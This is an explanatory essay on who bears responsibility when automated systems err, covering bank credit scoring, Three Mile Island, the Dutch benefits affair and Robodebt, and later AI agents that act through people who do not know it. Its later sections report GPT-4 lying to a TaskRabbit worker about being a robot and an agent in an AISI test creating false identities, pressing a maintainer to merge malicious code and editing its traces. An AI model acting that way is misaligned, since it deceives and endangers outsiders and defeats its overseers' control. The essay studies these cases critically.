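| Manager at the bank | The average profit at each score | How many applicants had a temporary drop in income | "I only set a cut-off" |
| Adviser | The light was red | The income field had made it red | "I only followed procedure" |

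All three defences are true. To spot the mistake, someone had to know both that the card counts only current income and that this applicant's income would soon rise. The developer knew the first fact and the applicant knew the second, but nobody knew both. If a person is responsible only for what she knew, nobody is responsible for this refusal.

But each of them could have found out more. The developer could have warned the bank about temporary incomes, the manager could have had someone reread a sample of refused applications, and the adviser could have asked why the woman earned so little. Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have found out, and how much employees can find out depends largely on their employer.

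### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a technical system fails, the employee closest to it can take the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it. This can happen without anyone planning it. The title compares the employee to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

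One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

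Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public blamed them out of proportion to the control they had and paid too little attention to whoever designed the control room.

A more recent case she discusses is harder to judge, because the human operator deserved some of the blame but may have received too much of it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone instead of doing her job, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture.

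Elish is mainly concerned with how people perceive responsibility. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, examines the law and uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person rubber-stamps the output. At some borders, software uses booking records and other data to select air passengers for police officers to search. Wagner argues that the officers have to search everyone the software selects, partly because the police use the results to test the software. If a search was a mistake, the officer is personally liable, while no legal framework holds the developers liable. His claim that officers never ignore a selection rests on conversations with people who know the field, so it needs better evidence.

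Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, covering the person's time, qualifications, support, authority and access to information, how far she has to adapt to the system, and how much liability she carries. Like the European regulators' test, these criteria count against the adviser's review and in favour of the analyst's.

Two of Wagner's criteria are open to objection. He treats heavy personal liability as a sign that someone is there to take the blame, but a surgeon also carries heavy liability and has real control. He also considers a person's authority insufficient if she rarely disagrees with the system, but the Polish job centres showed that a low override rate doesn't prove she lacks sufficient authority.

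### Two conditions for human control

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for preventing such gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but meant them to apply more widely. They count the people who operate a system as part of it, along with the software.

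They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. To test this, we ask whether the result would change accordingly if the facts were different. One image classifier gave good results when telling wolves from huskies. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it had learned to look for snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

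The bank's scorecard has a similar weakness. It works for most people because current income usually resembles future income, but the woman gets a red light with or without her employer's letter. The bank wants to lend to anyone who will be profitable, so the card fails to track even the bank's own reasons. If the adviser hears about the letter and knows the manual route, the result can change, and the bank's process as a whole then tracks what matters even though the software doesn't.

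The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it has, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the bank, the developer may know about the income field but expect advisers to catch the exceptions, while the head of lending may accept responsibility for refusals but believe that the software handles the exceptions.

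A head of lending who understands the card's limits and accepts responsibility for its results can meet this condition in the adviser's place. The adviser could then do her job without understanding the card. But the condition doesn't determine who should compensate an applicant. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make a system good, since a commander can have full control over a weapon and use it for an unlawful attack.

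Tracing also considers earlier choices. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people who use a system must check in advance whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make this check reasonably easy. An adviser who has worked with red lights for years and never asked what to do about a wrong one is partly responsible for the next mistake. She is much less responsible if she asked and her manager told her not to worry.

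### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay childcare benefits, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why an application had scored high.

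An official therefore knew that the computer had flagged a family as suspicious, but not what to look for or whether the reasons were bad ones. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If the screen had shown this, she might have objected, or at least discounted the score. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and related breaches.

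But better explanations of the scores would not have prevented most of the harm. Instead, many families came under suspicion because investigators looking into a childminding agency treated all its clients as possible fraudsters. The repayments were so large because the authorities interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 of her share might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

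In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") held ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the administrative courts responsible. The government resigned the following month, and public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

Some people inside the tax administration knew of the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote a memo concluding that the administration had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, giving each at least €30,000 in compensation and cancelling many of their debts.

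### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It ran from a pilot in April 2015 until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023. The Department of Human Services took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

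Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The scheme would count A$1,000 as her income for each fortnight in which she reported none, and calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff checked for such errors. They did about 20,000 manual reviews a year, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department sent people an income figure and left them to disprove it. Anyone who couldn't do so faced a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty, according to the same overview, as reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

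The people the department accused had to check its claims themselves, often without the old payslips they needed. They were also the first to be blamed, because the department wrote to them as if its own error were their debt. Elish uses her term for operators, but here the affected people were closest to the system's failure and had the least control over it.

The calculation needed only a division, so frontline staff could explain it more easily than an adviser can explain a score. Their problem was that the scheme no longer required them to investigate before it raised a debt. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) reports that staff told the Commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known they were recovering debts illegally. They may have been surer of this in hindsight. But *Frank and fearless advice in the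 robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014, before the scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, expressed reservations about the lack of testing.

A later inquiry into public servants' conduct found that employees had felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating. The New Daily (2024) reports that some senior staff had delegated unsustainable amounts of work to juniors and then deflected accountability. That workload was later used to explain why the department had paid so little attention to the scheme's legal risks.

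The fault lay in the decision to treat an average as proof of a debt, not in the software's arithmetic, which was correct. The Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. Ministers and senior officials could have discovered this without knowing anything about software. They could have asked a lawyer whether the Act allowed averaging, and acted on the answer.

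The Commission distinguished between ministers by what a person in each position should have found out. It criticised Michael Keenan for failing to satisfy himself that the scheme was legal, but concluded that Marise Payne could not reasonably have been expected to know of the legal concerns, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports. It referred former prime minister Scott Morrison and five senior officials, but no frontline staff, to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which has published a report on the six (2026).

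According to The New Daily, the government took more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, or about A$1,900 each. The Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. In 2019 Deanna Amato brought a test case that led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful, as The Conversation recounts. The government settled a class action the next year and cancelled all debts based on averaging. The New Daily puts the settlement at A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

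In both countries, official inquiries put most of the blame on people at the top, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the crumple zone. But assigning that blame took years and required a parliamentary inquiry and a royal commission, which no one will hold over a single refused loan.

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that employees have reason to fear being blamed for overriding a system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care,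 rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

An adviser who follows a red light is in much the same position as a doctor who accepts standard advice, because the bank treats the red light as normal practice. But the participants judged medical injuries as mock jurors, and a bank's internal review may follow different rules.

Observers may also blame a person more than a machine when both have failed. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports this result for crashes of cars in which a human and an automated driver shared control. The result fits Elish's argument, although participants read short descriptions and didn't have to decide anything about a real person.

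Automation can also weaken people's sense that they caused a result. When people feel that they have caused something, they tend to perceive a shorter delay between their action and its effect. Berberian and colleagues (2012) measured this perceived delay in a simulated flight task. As automation took over more of the task, participants perceived longer delays and reported less control. This suggests that a person who only confirms a result may not feel that she caused it, though it doesn't show that the participants would have denied responsibility for an accident.

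Employers can partly counteract this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making people accountable for other parts of the task did not have this benefit, so a bank that holds its advisers accountable for speed shouldn't expect more careful decisions.

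### Holding the organisation responsible

The law can make an organisation liable whatever its staff knew. Under the GDPR, a company whose breach harms someone must pay compensation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company can't escape liability merely by blaming an employee who failed to follow instructions.

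Holding the organisation liable makes more sense for a bank than searching for a guilty employee, because the bank can investigate and change its own process and the customer cannot. But liability requires a breach. The bank recorded the woman's income correctly and was free to refuse her, so she may have no claim even though everyone agrees that the result was silly. When the organisation is a government, taxpayers pay for any settlement, as they did with Robodebt, rather than the people who designed the system.

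Britain's financial regulators also hold named managers responsible. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority told MPs that under the senior managers regime "somebody is on the hook" for a firm's use of technology. That person might be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit. He added that "I did not understand it" is not a defence.

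The law is less strict than that sounds, because the regulator must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Geale said that the authority had acted against a high-cost lender that didn't adequately understand its algorithm, but he knew of no case in which it had told a firm that its managers lacked a sufficient grasp of its AI. In terms of the tracing condition, the regime ensures that someone knows she is responsible, but it can't ensure that she understands the system.

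Many firms don't claim to fully understand their models. In a survey cited by Tom Mutton of the Bank of England, 34 percent of firms reported complete understanding and 46 percent only partial understanding. Mutton first told the committee that 34 percent of managers felt they fully understood their models, and later that 34 percent of firms said they didn't. The survey supports his first statement.

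### The process or the single decision

Mutton compared supervising AI with supervising a trading desk, where the Bank of England can't check every position and instead looks at the framework around them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, reports a similar view from executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. They consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI, and want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. Credit scorecards aren't generative AI, but the argument applies to them fairly well.

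If the bank's head of lending added a field for expected income, every parent returning to work would benefit, while an adviser who spots the problem helps only the customer in front of her. The experiments described earlier also give little reason to rely on people who check one output after another.

Even a well-run process will produce some wrong answers, and the person who receives one needs somebody who can change it. Mutton conceded that prevention and detection won't catch everything and that firms need ways to put things right. Responsibility for the process therefore can't replace the manual route. It should include making sure that the route exists and that advisers and customers know about it.

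In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) goes further than the regulators, arguing that the right in Article 22 has failed to achieve any of its purposes, from accurate decisions to protecting dignity, and that the law should find other ways to support human agency. This conclusion seems too sweeping for consumer lending, where Züger and colleagues found that analysts had the time and authority to overrule the rating, but it applies much better to the adviser at the counter.

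### Vendors and records

A vendor could often help most by giving a clear warning. If the vendor had written "This card treats a temporary income as permanent," the bank would have had the fact it lacked. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to supply instructions that describe a system's limits. A vendor could still bury the warning in a 200-page manual and point to it after a complaint, so the bank also needs someone whose job is to read the manual and decide what to tell advisers.

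Suing the vendor will remain difficult. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and doesn't require the injured person to prove negligence. But it provides compensation only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

Good records would make it easier to assign responsibility under any of these rules. The Royal Commission had so little direct evidence of how Robodebt came about that it had to reconstruct events from emails, briefs and other documents. To avoid this, a bank should record when an employee agrees with the system as well as when she overrides it, and what was on her screen each time. This record would also protect an adviser who saw only a coloured light, because the bank couldn't later claim that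 she had reviewed the case.

### What staff should still answer for

If the organisation alone were always held responsible, employees would have less reason to look closely or speak up. The accountability experiment suggests that people check more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. Robodebt staff who believed the debts were illegal also can't claim they didn't know, although their managers gave them good reason to keep quiet.

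Wagner wants liability to match how much control a person has, and points to aviation as a model. A 2014 EU regulation calls for a "just culture" in reporting safety incidents. Front-line staff aren't punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. This is partly to encourage people to report mistakes so that the organisation can correct their causes.

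An adviser at the bank who passes on a red light has done nothing punishable if her training never mentioned the signal's limits. She should be held responsible if she has read the employer's letter, knows about the manual route and keeps quiet about it to save herself half an hour. In cases between these, her responsibility depends largely on whether she asked questions and what her manager replied.

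Wagner expects that if a token reviewer no longer shielded companies from liability, some companies would give their staff more time, training and authority. Others might remove the reviewer, which would at least make clear that the company had automated the decision.

Some duties don't depend on understanding the software. An adviser who doesn't know why the light is red can tell the customer so, instead of making up a reason, and pass the question to someone who can find out.

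## AI agents that act through people who do not know it

Someone who runs an errand for an AI agent may have nobody to ask about it, whereas a bank adviser who can't explain a red light can ask her manager. One person's refusal also offers little protection, because the agent chooses whom to ask and can try someone else. If nine people in ten would turn down a suspicious request and the agent asks 20 people, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

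An agent can also divide a task among several people. One might photograph a building, another rent a van and a third wait for a delivery, and each job would look harmless. The bank adviser could have found out about the employer's letter by asking the customer one more question. But if the person renting the van asks questions, the answers come from the agent, which can make up any name or reason.

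Criminals have long recruited people who do not know they are helping with a crime, for instance to pass stolen money through their bank accounts. An AI agent makes it easier to send many requests and adapt each one to its reader. It can also deceive people without any human having decided to do so, and tests have produced examples of this. There is less evidence from commerce, and the legal debate still relies mostly on hypothetical cases.

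### The hired worker in the GPT-4 test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one episode from these tests. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he sent the solution.

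ARC Evals later published its log of the episode, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that the evaluators helped the model a good deal.

| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person | Researchers, in the opening instructions |
| The name "Mary Brown", the TaskRabbit account and the payment card | Researchers |
| The job description and the offer of $20 | Model |
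| The typing and clicking | A researcher, following the model's commands |
| The idea of asking this worker to solve the CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced the model's own next step |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | Model |

Nobody told the model to lie when the worker asked his question, but the researchers had already deceived him into believing that he was working for a woman called Mary.

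The system card mentions almost none of this help, only that someone had prompted the model to reason out loud. Its account stops when the worker sends his answer. According to the log, the CAPTCHA expired before the model could use the answer, and the researcher ended the attempt. The worker had already opened an account for "Mary" and solved one CAPTCHA before the model lied to him, and he might have carried on if it had told him the truth. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* gave the impression that the lie had got him to take the job.

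The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could organise people by itself, and OpenAI reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. It is better evidence for the narrower point that the model wrote a lie when a worker asked directly who he was dealing with and the truth might have held up the task.

### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people openly. Y Combinator, an investor in the company, describes it on its page *RentAHuman* as a marketplace where agents "coordinate and pay people to do real world work". According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, though that figure comes from the platform itself.

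Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs that the site showed publicly on 20 February. They used the account identifiers, which the site's server assigns, to work out how each job was submitted. Of the 303 jobs, 204 came through the ordinary web form, 52 through a programming interface, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

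About a third of the jobs (99) came through software. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, since a program can also fill in a web form. Autonomous agents may have posted fewer than 99, though, because a person can use either software route. Some accounts were clearly automated. One posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another asked for results at an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could read. A person could still have written those programs and chosen every job.

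The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", whichever route they had used. Someone who joins RentAHuman expects that an AI may be hiring, so the label misleads less there than it would on TaskRabbit. The worker is less likely to know what the job is for or who is behind it. Seven of the jobs paid people to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer online. Mehta and Deshkumar class this as reconnaissance, but the jobs could equally have come from a service that keeps opening hours up to date. The caller couldn't tell which, and the librarian would hear a human voice, as listeners did when people spoke a chatbot's words.

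Two researchers independently looked for jobs that posed a security risk and sorted them into six classes:

- opening accounts in bulk,
- impersonating someone at work,
- gathering or checking information,
- manipulating social media,
- getting round login codes, and
- referral fraud.

The counts for these classes add up to 35 jobs, whereas a test of filters in the same study treats 51 as abusive. Even 35 may be too many, because one of the jobs appears to be harmless. The study lists it as a delivery to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what is evidently the same advert, in which an agent asks someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi. The most explicit request for impersonation, at $60 an hour, came through the web form. It asked a software engineer to take over another person's job interviews and daily meetings, so whoever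 accepted would have known about the deception.

The study has much more data on what posters asked for than on what anyone did. Its figures for how many of the 12,049 worker places were filled are inconsistent, but all are below 3 percent. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters get the work done during the application stage and then don't pay. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a job required, sent proof, and heard nothing more, but a single trial can't show how common this is.

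Press reports make the market look larger. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* gives a figure of more than 11,000 job ads, but this probably counts places rather than listings. On the day of the study, the site's front page advertised 12,049 jobs, which is exactly the number of places in the 303 listings.

Some of the jobs were advertising. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* summarises two days that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent on the site. No agent approached him, although he charged only $5 an hour. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic for an AI start-up. He hesitated, and received ten messages in 24 hours. He earned nothing from his time on the site. Wilkins makes a broader complaint in the title of *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring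 a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, and notes that in the early days there were many people on the site but no agents to be found.

According to Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, Eva Wolfangel of the German newspaper Die Zeit tried RentAHuman and interviewed people whom agents had supposedly hired. The blog concludes that the story of autonomous agents hiring people wasn't true. This second-hand summary may be too sweeping. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. But nobody has shown that such cases are common. RentAHuman is good evidence that many people will offer to work for an unknown employer, since the median job drew 29 applications, but it is weak evidence that agents are recruiting them without human direction.

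### An agent as supervisor

An agent could also manage people hired in the ordinary way. Documented cases are scarce, and the clearest was an experiment. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a company, HurumoAI, and gave almost every job to an AI agent. He then hired a human intern, Julia, to see how a person would respond to being supervised by an agent.

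The agents often gave Julia tasks and then lost track of them. One sent her 11 messages in a minute, repeatedly asking how she was. Her supervisor, an agent called Megan, fired her by voicemail and then contacted her as if she still worked there. Even so, Julia said she felt less judged than she would by human colleagues and more comfortable sharing ideas.

That remark shows that she knew about the agents at some point. Rock-Torcivia's article doesn't mention what Ratliff told her when he hired her, so the case can't show how someone behaves when they mistake an AI manager for a person. Some of the company's contacts on LinkedIn may have made that mistake. LinkedIn soon banned most of the agents' profiles under its policy against bots, but the profile of Kyle, the AI co-chief executive, gathered more than 300 connections before LinkedIn removed it.

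### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to act through someone who had not offered to work for anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

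That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can inspect the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

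On a site like RentAHuman, an agent can replace a worker who says no. Here only a few people could approve the change, so the agent couldn't just find someone more willing. It made the request seem to come from several people instead. Agreement among apparent strangers looks like independent support, and the maintainer could not easily have known that one system was behind them.

Unlike someone who collects a parcel, the maintainer could inspect the harmful code, and a reviewer can judge code without knowing who wrote it. The maintainer could also block the change by refusing to approve it. AISI says that a member of the public separately suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

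The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, and AISI never instructed them to deceive anyone. In 2023, by contrast, the researchers had supplied both the plan to use a person and the false name.

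According to a passage in the technical report that Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain whether the model treated the maintainer as a real person or as part of the exercise. The answer matters for predicting what the model would do outside a test, but the maintainer would have faced the same pressure either way.

### When nobody intended the crime

If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have taken the decisive step in the plan without knowing about it. English criminal law has long dealt with people in this position, who are known as innocent agents. Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, gives the example of a man named Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was not convicted, because she didn't know about the poison.

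The doctrine moves responsibility from an innocent person to the guilty person acting through them. If a man tells an AI agent to organise a robbery and it hires an unsuspecting driver, the man is liable and the driver isn't. But Krook also imagines a user who only tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company and arrange meetings. The workers think it is an ordinary business, and the user is shocked to learn that it isn't. The agent isn't a legal person and can't be convicted, so there is no guilty person to hold responsible under the doctrine.

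Several other rules might apply, and Krook discusses most of them.

| Possible basis | Whom it could reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful blindness | A worker who suspected a crime and chose not to ask | A well-divided task may give no grounds for suspicion |
| Recklessness | A user who knew that the agent might break the law and ran the risk | It is enough only for some crimes, and a prosecutor must prove what the user knew |
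| Negligence | A user or developer who didn't take reasonable care | The harm must have been foreseeable, and the usual result is compensation rather than conviction |
| Strict liability | Whoever the law names, regardless of fault | Parliament would probably have to create it for AI agents |

Negligence will probably become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. In 2023 a user could plausibly have said that nobody expects a program to deceive strangers. AISI's report weakens that defence, at least for a professional who gives a similar agent open access to the internet. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider its own agent's access quickly enough as models improved. If the code had damaged someone's business, that admission would have helped the owner claim compensation, even though AISI intended no attack.

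Krook sets out five scenarios with four parties in each and finds that the party isn't liable in nine of the 20 combinations. This count makes the gap look bigger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, and the law hasn't failed just because it can't convict a tool. The gap that matters is a scenario in which no person is liable, and the pyramid scheme is the clearest case. In another scenario, the user is untraceable. That user may well be guilty under existing law, and the difficulty is finding them, as with any anonymous fraudster.

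Krook points out, though, that if the user can't be traced, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. That would make the worker a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

For this reason, it seems a mistake to make both users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, as Krook himself proposes. There is a good case for this with users, who choose the agent, give it money and can limit what it may do. A worker who rents a van can do none of these things, and strict liability would punish him even if he had asked every sensible question. Krook's other suggestion for workers, a duty to take reasonable care, is fairer because it depends on what they can see. If an agent asks a worker to receive a huge bank transfer, he ought to make enquiries first, but he has no obvious reason to if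 it asks him to confirm a library's opening hours.

### What workers could learn, and what websites could check

Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label job posters accurately and show whether a job came through the web form or through software. RentAHuman's server already records the route, so showing it would take little work. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider might argue that it is obvious on a site called RentAHuman.

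Such a label would have answered the TaskRabbit worker's question. It would be less help to the person phoning the library, who needs to know who wants the information and why. A website can check an account holder's identity but can't verify a stated purpose, and a poster with bad intentions will state a harmless one.

Krook discusses proposals to tie every agent's actions to an identified human, who would be held responsible for them. This would help the police and give the worker a name to look up. It would miss people who run freely available models on their own computers under false identities, unless websites refused to deal with unidentified agents. Even then, enforcement would be imperfect, judging by Kyle's 300 connections on LinkedIn.

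Websites can also screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules that looked for signs such as requests to create accounts, contact outside the platform, or many places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, and the researchers had classified only one of those as harmless. This result probably overstates how well the rules work, because they wrote the rules after classifying the jobs and tested them on the same jobs. They concede that a careful poster could evade the rules by changing the wording.

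A task divided into separate jobs would be hard to detect even under better rules. A website could compare all the jobs from one account to check whether they fit together. But if the agent spread the photograph, the van and the delivery over several accounts or websites, each job would be checked separately and would pass.

The check could instead come before the agent posts anything. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that software connecting agents to such marketplaces should require a person's explicit approval for high-risk jobs. They found that an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, had posted seven software and design jobs, and they suggest that a developer may not know when an assistant does this. An approval step would at least tell the developer that the agent was about to hire someone, and would make it harder for the developer to deny responsibility afterwards.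 But an owner whose agent makes many such requests could end up approving them too quickly to consider each one.
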